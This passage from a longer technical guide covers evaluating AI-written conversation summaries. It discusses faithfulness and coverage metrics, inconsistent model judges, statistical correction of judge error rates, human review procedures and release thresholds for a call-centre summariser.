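Sung's team designed SAUCE for rambling calls between friends and relatives, which have no clear purpose and no reference summaries. GPT-4o first splits the summary into single facts, and an entailment model, DeBERTa-v3, compares each fact with every five-line piece of the conversation. For coverage, which corresponds to completeness, GPT-4o lists the 20 most important facts in the conversation, and the entailment model looks for each one in the lines of the summary. GPT-4o makes this list five times and SAUCE pools the results, so a fact that recurs counts more. With *e*(*a*, *f*) for the entailment model's score that fact *f* follows from text *a*, the two measures are

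$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{1}{|F_S|}\sum_{f\in F_S}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{c}\,e(c,f)>0.9\right]\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|F_X|}\sum_{f\in F_X}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{s}\,e(s,f)>0.9\right]$$

*F*ₛ is the set of facts from the summary, *F*ₓ is the pooled list from the conversation, *c* is a piece of the conversation and *s* is a line of the summary. The bracket equals 1 if the best match passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. SAUCE also outputs the list of facts with their matches, so a developer can see which facts failed.

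The weak point is the entailment step, which Sung's team tested on statements that people had written about English telephone calls. When the model could search the whole call, as it does in SAUCE, it accepted 92.2% of the supported statements but rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported ones. Most of the wrongly accepted statements had the tense or the speakers swapped. In one call, speaker A says that another man plays on the television series *Murphy Brown*, and the model accepted the statement that A plays on it. It could easily make the same mistake with the broadband summary in which the customer, rather than the agent, will ring back. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 increased the correct rejections to 61.4% but reduced the correct acceptances to 85.0%. The researchers kept 0.9 because they considered recognising supported facts more important.

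If the first pair of rates held for real summaries, a summary with no true facts would still score about 60% for faithfulness. Some of the test labels were doubtful, so the real figure may be lower.

The main experiment used calls in Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish that averaged about ten minutes. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word English summary of each call twice, once from a human transcript and translation and once from an automatic transcript and its machine translation. Both summaries were scored against the human version. All figures are percentages.

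| Calls | Word error rate | Coverage, human text | Coverage, machine text | Faithfulness, human text | Faithfulness, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49.7 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| Mandarin | 34.1 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 96.9 | 93.3 |
| Russian | 34.3 | 50.4 | 36.8 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| Spanish | 22.9 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 94.4 | 91.7 |

Coverage fell by 40% for Arabic and by 13% to 30% in the other results, so only the Arabic result comes close to Sung and colleagues' description of coverage as nearly halved. Faithfulness stayed above 90% throughout. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o writing more generic summaries when the text was full of errors, since generic statements are seldom wrong.

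One Spanish call suggests that the summaries also became less accurate. In the human version, a relative called Ernesto has bought a car and is learning to drive, but in the summary of the machine version he is planning to buy one. Coverage for this call fell from 60% to 20%, while faithfulness fell only from 94% to 84%. A model judge that graded the summaries' consistency with the human version scored them 0.90 across all four languages before the errors and 0.70 after them. Since the entailment model accepts so many unsupported statements, the true loss of faithfulness is probably larger than SAUCE shows.

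### Why faithfulness alone rewards vague summaries

Suppose a model summarises the broadband call as "The customer had a connection problem and the agent arranged a visit." Both facts are true, so the summary is 100% faithful. But it doesn't mention that the connection drops every evening, that the engineer is coming on Monday, that the customer asked about cancelling or that the agent promised to ring back. If those four are the key facts, the summary's coverage is zero.

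A faithfulness score can therefore rise when a summariser is used on a new kind of conversation and puts less information in its summaries, as probably happened with the systems trained on Reddit threads.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured the share of claims that were supported and the share of relevant facts stated in explanations of Formula 1 races, where timing data provide a complete list of the relevant facts. Among six leading models writing in Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported claims (0.89) but stated only 0.46 of the relevant facts. It came last when Santillana combined the two figures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.82 and 0.84. When the prompt asked for every relevant fact, the average share of relevant facts stated by five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

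How the scores are combined also matters. *TrueBrief* (2026) takes the plain average of completeness and faithfulness to avoid rewarding very short summaries. But a summary with perfect faithfulness and a completeness of 0.10 still gets 0.55. Santillana's harmonic mean, the same formula as F1, gives it 0.18. A release test is safer with a separate minimum for each score.

### Judges that contradict themselves

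A model judge reads the transcript, the summary and a written definition of the quality to grade. The simplest kind returns one grade. Others check the summary fact by fact, as Zhou and colleagues did in both directions. A judge can use the whole conversation to work out who "I" refers to, which entailment models do badly. However, the judges that Ramnath and colleagues tested still performed close to chance at detecting changed meanings.

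Model judges also give different verdicts on the same summary from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models decide whether summaries, mostly of news, were consistent with their source, and ran each model three times with the same prompt. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They usually treat 0.8 as good. The other columns give balanced accuracy against human labels.

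| Judge | Agreement with itself | One run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Taking the majority answer from three runs improved every judge by one to three points. Switching off random sampling makes a judge's answers consistent but not necessarily correct. The researchers conclude that switching it off hurts performance, though the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are about the size of the normal variation between runs.

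More recent judges are steadier, at least in their average scores. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers to factual questions five times for each of three models. The average grade moved by less than 0.002, and 86% to 90% of the answers got the same grade every time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that repeating an evaluation of chatbot answers moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. Asking the judge for only a label moved the overall score by four points. Neither study graded summaries, but the findings probably apply to them too. If the prompt stays the same, one run may be enough to compare two summarisers over a thousand calls, but it is a poor basis for deciding which calls a person should look at.

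### What a judge's score leaves out

A judge's grade may also poorly reflect what the model has worked out internally. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tested this with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which graded 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before it gave its grade. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on 1,280 of the summaries to predict experts' grades from a few dozen features of these activations, and tested it on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha.

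| Quality | Gemma 3, its grade | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, its grade | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probes usually did better than the judges' grades, but not better than Gemma's grades for consistency, the quality closest to faithfulness. The probes had an advantage because they learned from 1,280 expert grades and the judges saw none. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test sets. So some of the gain may come from learning the experts' habits.

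Both judges disagreed with the experts about fluency more than chance would produce, possibly because all the summaries were in lower case and the grading instructions required text without formatting problems. A judge with the same instructions might mark down a contractor's notes for lacking capitals, whatever their content.

### A judge that did better than annotators

The best evidence for model judges on real support conversations comes from Airbnb's *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*. GPT-4o and human annotators answered the same yes-or-no questions about machine-written notes on 522 cases. The annotators made three passes, and their majority answer was used. An expert auditor then supplied the correct labels. Precision appears to be the share of flagged notes that were faulty, and recall the share of faulty notes that were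 flagged.

| Question | Judge: precision / recall / F1 | Annotators: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer's issue covered? | 0.94 / 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Is the agent's commitment covered? | 0.39 / 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Is the note truthful? | 0.41 / 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.46 / 0.39 |

The judge had the higher F1 on all three questions and worked about 15 times as fast. But on truthfulness, about six in ten of the notes it flagged were truthful, and it missed more than a quarter of the untruthful ones. The published figures imply that about 5% of the notes were untruthful and that the judge flagged about 9%, so its count would have overstated how many were untruthful.

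Airbnb used the same kind of judge to compare four models on 1,200 conversations. Truthfulness ranged from 0.989 to 0.996, while completeness was 0.585 for the base Mixtral model, 0.842 for the best fine-tuned version and 0.846 for GPT-4o. The judge raises so many false alarms and misses so many errors that the small differences in truthfulness are weak evidence of which model is safer. The gain in completeness is large enough to trust, at least for Airbnb's own cases.

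### Correcting the judge's error rate

An organisation can measure a judge's mistakes on the new conversations and correct for them. Reviewers take a random sample of summaries and mark each as faulty or sound without seeing the judge's verdict, which might influence them. The sample has to include summaries the judge passed so that reviewers can find the errors it missed. Sensitivity, *s*ₑ, is the share of faulty summaries the judge flags. Specificity, *s*ₚ, is the share of sound summaries it passes.

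If the true error rate is π, the judge flags a share *p* made up of the faulty summaries it catches and the sound ones it wrongly flags. Solving for π gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

$$p=\pi s_e+(1-\pi)(1-s_p)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \hat\pi=\frac{p+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

Suppose that the broadband company has reviewers label 200 summaries of its own calls and 200 of the contractor's, and then runs the judge on another 1,000 of each. These numbers are invented:

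| | Own calls | Contractor's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries in the sample | 40 | 60 |
| Faulty summaries that the judge flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Sound summaries in the sample | 160 | 140 |
| Sound summaries that the judge flagged | 8 | 7 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flagged among the other 1,000 | 22% | 22% |
| Corrected error rate | 20% | 31% |

The judge flags 22% of the summaries in both places, but it misses more of the errors in summaries of the contractor's calls. The corrected error rate for those calls is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.55, or 31%, so the equal raw figures hide a large drop in quality.

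The corrected rate is uncertain because the labelled samples are small. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\pi)^2\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0}+\hat\pi^2\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of summaries that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty summaries that people labelled. A weak judge makes the denominator small and the interval wide. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval is 15% to 25% for the company's own calls and 22% to 41% for the contractor's.

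The reviewers' labels alone give a better estimate for the contractor's calls. The reviewers found 60 faulty summaries in 200, or 30%, with an interval of about 24% to 36%. By Lee's formula, when a fifth of the summaries are faulty, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity gives a better estimate than the labels only if both exceed about 89%, even if it grades unlimited summaries. None of the seven judges that Lee's team tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough, though the strongest came close.

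A method called PPI++ combines both sources. It starts from the reviewers' rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the unlabelled and labelled summaries. If the judge is weak, the fraction shrinks and the estimate stays close to the reviewers' rate. In the example, it gives about 30%, with an interval of roughly 25% to 36%.

### When the correction misleads

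A judge's error rates can change on new data, so measuring them once may not be enough. Lee's team shows that their correction still works when the share of faulty summaries changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the example they don't, so applying the rates from the company's own calls to the contractor's would give an estimate of 20% faulty summaries instead of 31%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which one judge, checking whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, had an error rate of 2.3% for films and 21.8% for Amazon products.

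Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is riskier still, because the judge may spot one model's errors more reliably than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. In the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind, and after a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting *s*ₑ + *s*ₚ − 1 for each model, with its interval, and weakening the conclusion when the value is low or differs between models.

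Very small samples can produce impossible results. In the catalogue study, specificity for films was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected error rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of error. When such a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate without human labels.

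Some teams use a judge's stated confidence, for example by having a person check every summary where it is below 0.8. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether an adjustment that makes these confidences realistic on one task still works on another. They used 13 judges and eight tasks, including one with SAMSum summaries. An adjustment fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a simpler one fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. The SAMSum labels came mostly from a ROUGE threshold, so the result is weaker evidence for summaries than for the other tasks. The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two tasks was a poor predictor of whether the old adjustment would fail.

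## Human review of summaries

Measuring a model judge's error rate requires human labels, and on a new kind of conversation the reviewers' own count of errors may be the best estimate available. But reviewers also miss errors and disagree about what counts as one. How useful their labels are depends on which conversations they read, the order in which they work, and who they are.

### Choosing the conversations

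Reviewers need a random sample from each source of conversations to estimate how often a summariser fails in ordinary use. A random sample will contain few of the calls where failure is most likely or most serious, such as complaints, cancellations, very long calls and calls with poor sound, so the company should add a second sample of those calls.

The number of errors can differ greatly between kinds of conversation. Draper and colleagues tested seven products, which made a median of five errors on a consultation about a skin rash and none on one about headaches, where the doctor was clear about the diagnosis and treatment. The products also wrote notes of about the same length for an eleven-minute consultation as for a five-minute one, so long conversations are an obvious place to look for omissions. Some errors occur in only one kind of conversation. Fox and colleagues found that two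 of their three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. All 42 of these findings came from ten consultations, so a small random sample could easily have missed them.

The two samples shouldn't simply be added together. Suppose that cancellations make up 10% of the contractor's calls. Reviewers check 100 cancellations and 100 other calls, and find a severe error in 15 and 4 of the summaries. The pooled rate is 19 in 200, or 9.5%, but it treats half of all calls as cancellations. Weighting each rate *r* by the real share *w* of that kind of call gives

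$$\hat r=\sum_k w_k r_k=0.1\times 0.15+0.9\times 0.04=0.051$$

or about 5%.

### Reading and marking

Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote a summary, so someone else has to remove the labels and shuffle the summaries. The fine-tuned model's style may still reveal which ones it wrote, which is another reason to ask the base model to use the same format.

Before reading the summary, the reviewer reads the transcript and writes down the facts that the summary's reader will need. For the broadband call, the list would include the evening dropouts and the agent's promise to ring back. Someone who reads the summary first is likely to judge the call by what the summary mentions, as Tang's annotators found. If the transcript comes from a speech recogniser, the reviewer also needs the recording. Otherwise a "not" that the recogniser missed will go unnoticed, because the summary will match the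 transcript.

Next, the reviewer marks each sentence of the summary as supported, unsupported or unclear, and notes the transcript passage they based the mark on. They then mark the facts on their list that the summary leaves out. Finally, they grade each error by what would happen if nobody corrected it. In the flawed broadband summary, the invented apology is a minor error, but the statement that the customer will ring back is a severe one.

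Reviewers need a written standard before they start, because the standard strongly affects how many errors they count. Fox's team had an AI model review the same candidate errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one, with everything else unchanged. It accepted 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share accepted varied between products by a factor of 4.5 under the strict instruction but only 1.2 under the lenient one, and two products swapped places in the ranking. People may be less sensitive to the wording, but an organisation that compares two summarisers should at least use the same written instructions for both.

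Reviewers should also look for errors themselves, not just confirm a program's suggestions. Fox's team gave a physician 30 suggested errors, of which AI reviewers had accepted 21 and rejected nine, without saying which. The physician judged 29 of them to be genuine. A clinician from outside the study accepted all 16 in another set, including four that the AI reviewers had rejected. Nearly all the suggestions may have been right, since the rejected ones came from those that the AI reviewers considered important. But the researchers acknowledge that clinicians may tend to accept a suggested error when asked to check it.

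### Fifty doctors and 450 notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of acted consultations, with 25 notes for each of 18 variations in the prompt or workflow. They recruited 50 doctors, who had to complete a short course and pass a questionnaire before taking part. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then every sentence of the transcript against the note. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

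| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published totals, and they look much worse than the percentages above them. A note has about 29 sentences, so if hallucinations fell at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one in about 35% of the notes. The omission rate is a share of all the sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk, so the notes must have left out more than 3.45% of the clinically relevant facts.

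Both rates combine results from all 18 variations, so neither describes a single system. One version, which listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another that used only a structured prompt produced four. After further changes to the prompt, the errors fell to one major hallucination and ten major omissions. The researchers conclude that their best versions had lower error rates than those published for notes written by people. That is encouraging, but they had repeatedly revised the prompts in response to earlier results, and 25 notes is a small sample. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving.

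### Why one label per summary misleads

Asking for a single verdict on the whole summary is much quicker. Many public datasets contain only such verdicts, and their users assume that a summary labelled faithful has no unsupported sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested in *Averaging Bias* whether annotators apply this strict rule.

Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* of a summary is faithful and 0 if it isn't, and let the summary have *M* sentences. The strict rule takes the minimum of these values, so one bad sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. An annotator who goes by overall impression behaves more as if taking the average:

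$$\text{Strict}=\min_i s_i\qquad \text{Average}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i$$

If one of a summary's three sentences is unfaithful, the summary scores 0 when every sentence must be faithful and 0.67 when the sentence scores are averaged. An annotator who accepts "mostly right" will call the whole summary faithful.

The datasets don't record how annotators reached their verdicts, so the researchers had to infer it. They had five open models judge each sentence, combined the results by taking the minimum and the average, and measured how well each correlated with the human label. If the annotators follow the strict rule and the model makes no mistakes, the minimum matches their labels perfectly, while the average has a correlation of about 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which 90% of sentences are faithful. An average that does at least as well as the minimum therefore suggests that annotators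 were lenient.

However, mistakes by the judging model can produce the same pattern. A single false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the average of three sentences by only a third, so a poor judge distorts the minimum more. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated, for each dataset, how many sentences a judge could get wrong before the test stopped working. To check that the judges were good enough, they labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts or the original labels.

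The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five judges. The fourth column gives the share of summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges flagged a sentence. The last column shows what one annotator found when checking a sample of those sentences against the source.

| Dataset | Minimum | Average | Flagged by all five | Flagged sentences really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
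| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other (mixed sources) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm (long documents and meetings) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval (news) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average had the higher correlation for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two datasets. These correlations are weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues suggest for their conclusion that human labels are measurably lenient. HaluEval has no human verdicts. Its creators treated the published news summaries as faithful and altered copies as unfaithful. On AggreFact-Other, the researchers could use only 28 of their own sentence labels. The test works on AggreFact-CNN only if a judge gets fewer than 17.5% of sentences wrong. The measured error rates were 12% to 16%, but their margins of error extend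 well above that limit, contrary to what the researchers write.

The manual check is more convincing because most of the flagged sentences were unfaithful. The researchers found something similar in dialogue. They took the 4,903 summary sentences that Tang's linguists had labelled for *TofuEval* and split each into about five claims. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful. A manual check of ten of these sentences confirmed the error in four. One sentence states that a city will provide land for housing, when the council had only heard a recommendation to approve the terms. If four in ten is typical, about 6% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error, though ten is too few to be sure.

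Reviewers should therefore judge each sentence separately, and split long sentences into individual claims. A spreadsheet can apply the strict rule afterwards. Scores for overall quality can be even less reliable than a single verdict on faithfulness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice with a standard questionnaire, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.07.

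### Who should review

Reviewers can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Evidence for this comes from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote about the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries and compared the three sets of ratings.

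| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model judge and experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Model judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The same judge looks fairly good or useless depending on whose ratings it is compared with. A weak judge can't explain this, since the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't rating at random.

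Narayanan also found that the system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. A company that used ratings like the crowdworkers' to choose between a fine-tuned model and its base model would learn almost nothing, even if its reviewers were consistent.

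This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone, so Narayanan can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the procedure. SummEval also contains only news. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* also compares crowd and expert ratings of its news summaries. The crowd agreed with the experts much less than either model judge did on coherence, consistency and relevance.

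Crowdworkers can do better under closer control. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, three crowdworkers rated each summary on separate qualities, in random order and without knowing its source, while the researchers monitored their agreement. The crowdworkers ranked human summaries above those of the five models in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and model judges ranked them higher in 70% to 95%.

The broadband company's natural reviewers are the people who use the notes. An agent who takes over cases knows what a colleague needs to find, and someone on the cancellations team will notice when a note omits a customer's wish to leave. An outsider can still check whether the transcript supports each sentence of a note, if the calls contain little jargon. Any new reviewer should first mark a small set of summaries that experienced staff have already reviewed, so the company can see whether the new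 reviewer finds the same errors.

### Agreement and disputes

Two reviewers should mark each summary separately, because one person will miss some errors. Comparing their marks also shows how clear the instructions are. For yes-or-no labels, a common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which *MAPLE* (2026), a dataset of medical summaries, uses for its sentence labels. If *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

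$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose that two reviewers, Ana and Ben, mark 200 summary sentences:

| | Ben: unsupported | Ben: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: unsupported | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Ana: supported | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Ana and Ben agree on 186 of the 200 sentences, so *p*ₒ is 0.93. Ana marks 10% of sentences as unsupported and Ben 9%. By chance, both would mark a sentence as unsupported 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% of the time and as supported 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.828. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or 0.59. The 93% agreement is high only because most sentences are supported. Of the 26 sentences that at least one reviewer marked as unsupported, both marked only 12.

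The table also gives a rough idea of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose all 26 marked sentences are genuine errors. Ana found 12 of Ben's 18, or two thirds. If her 20 are also two thirds of all the errors, there are about 30 in total, and both reviewers missed about four. That estimate is probably too low, because some errors are hard for everybody to notice.

The company should calculate agreement before the reviewers discuss anything. In SummEval, the experts' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after the experts had seen one another's scores. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to give in to each other, so agreement measured afterwards no longer shows how well two people would agree independently. The two reviewers then go through their differences using the transcript, and a senior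 colleague decides any they can't resolve.

Reviewers are likely to disagree more about what matters than about what is true. Haldar and Hockenmaier report an alpha among experts of 0.80 for consistency with the source and 0.40 for relevance. Severity is somewhat easier to agree on if the grades have written definitions. When Fox's physician graded 20 missing facts on a written three-grade scale, 14 grades matched the automatic ones and the other six were one grade away.

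### How many summaries to review

Finding no severe errors doesn't mean that there are none. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Summaries reviewed, none with a severe error | Highest plausible rate |
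|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The Beyond Transcription Challenge had three realistic recordings, and the French study had five company debates. Even a model that performed flawlessly on one of these sets could still make severe errors in nearly half of all summaries.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every severe error. If one reviewer catches only two thirds of them, as Ana did with the errors Ben found, then finding none in 300 summaries limits the true rate to 1.5%, not 1%. With both reviewers, who together caught an estimated 26 of 30, the limit is about 1.1%. At 15 minutes per summary, two reviewers would need 150 hours in total to each check all 300, so few organisations will be able to show by review alone that the rate is much below 1%.

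When reviewers do find errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate, where *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a 2024 trial with real patients at a Californian health system. In the trial, 31 physicians used a commercial program to draft 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the reviewed notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 19 notes, or 5.3% (interval 3.4% to 8.2%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

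The real uncertainty is larger than the interval, which treats the 356 notes as independent even though each physician reviewed about 11 and graded severity by personal judgement. The team had asked each physician to review 20 notes, and those that busy physicians skipped may differ from those they reviewed. The physicians had been present at the visits, which helped them notice omissions. But each note had only one reviewer, who worked from memory a median of four hours after the visit, without a transcript. The physicians may well have missed errors that a comparison with the transcript would have revealed, in which case the true rate is higher than 5.3%.

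## Deciding on release and checking afterwards

The broadband company should decide before testing which results would be bad enough to stop a release. Otherwise, people could relax the limits later to suit a model that took months to build. The company should apply the limits to each kind of call separately, because a good average can hide poor results on one kind.

### A release rule for a call centre

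Suppose that the company has tuned a model on its own broadband calls. It wants to use the model on those calls, on its calls about television packages and on the contractor's calls. Reviewers check 200 summaries of each kind, and count a summary as fully correct if it contains every key fact and nothing unsupported. The model may go live on a kind of call only if it stays within five limits:

1. **Severe errors.** The top of the 95% interval for the share of summaries with a severe error is below 5%.
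2. **Omissions.** The summaries leave out no more than 5% of the key facts.
3. **Gap.** The share of fully correct summaries is at most 10 points lower than on the company's broadband calls.
4. **Altered transcripts.** The model fails no more than 3 of 60 pairs of original and altered calls.
5. **Base model.** The bottom of the 95% interval for the tuned model's lead over the prompted base model, in fully correct summaries, is no lower than −3 points.

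The fifth limit allows a small loss because no sample can prove that there is no loss. The table shows invented results, with the relevant end of the interval in brackets.

| | Broadband calls | Television calls | Contractor's calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all calls | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Severe errors | 1.0% (3.6%) | 1.5% (4.3%) | 6.0% (10.2%) | 1.6% (2.7%) |
| Key facts left out | 3% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
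| Fully correct summaries | 85% | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Gap to broadband calls | – | 5 points | 15 points | 8 points |
| Altered pairs failed | 1 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3% |
| Lead over base model | 17 (10) | 13 (6) | 5 (−2) | 15 (10) |

The averages, weighted by the share of each kind of call, are all within the limits, but the contractor's calls fail the first four. These calls make up a tenth of the total and account for more than a third of the severe errors. They meet the fifth limit, so the tuned model can be better than its base model and still not be good enough to use.

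The first limit, at most three severe errors in 200 summaries, is strict. A model with a true severe-error rate of 5% would pass only about 1% of the time, but one with an acceptable rate of 1.5% would fail about 35% of the time. Reviewing more summaries would reduce the risk of failing an acceptable model. The fourth limit is much looser, because three failures in 60 pairs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

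### Who sets the limits

The team that tuned the model has an interest in releasing it, so someone else should set the limits. The obvious choice is the manager responsible for the consequences of a wrong note, advised by the staff who use the notes.

One way to choose a limit is to estimate how many severe errors would remain after staff have checked the notes. If there are *N* calls a month, a share *r* of summaries has a severe error and staff correct a share *c* of these, the number left is

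$$E=N\,r\,(1-c)$$

If a company takes 10,000 calls a month, 1.6% of the notes are faulty and agents correct half of those, 80 faulty notes remain each month. A broadband company might accept 80 missed callbacks and wrong visit dates, but a hospital couldn't accept 80 wrong doses and would need a better model, more thorough checking or both.

Staff's own notes are a useful comparison for a model's. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* reports completeness scores of 0.871 for notes by Airbnb's model and 0.624 for notes by its support staff. If Airbnb required a higher score than its staff achieve, it could reject a model that would improve its records.

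Organisations that do the same work can set different limits on where a tool may be used. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, of AI tools that social workers at 17 councils use to record conversations and draft documents from them. According to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company, some councils bar the tools from statutory assessments, decisions about a person's mental capacity and work to protect people from harm. Others allow them in statutory work if the social worker reviews the result and the person has consented.

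### Official guidance in health care

Health regulators in Britain don't set an error limit either. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, published guidance in July 2026 on which note-writing tools count as medical devices, titled *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. A tool that only summarises a consultation, for a clinician to review before the note enters the patient's record, isn't a medical device unless its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. A tool that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, as is one that saves notes and orders tests without review.

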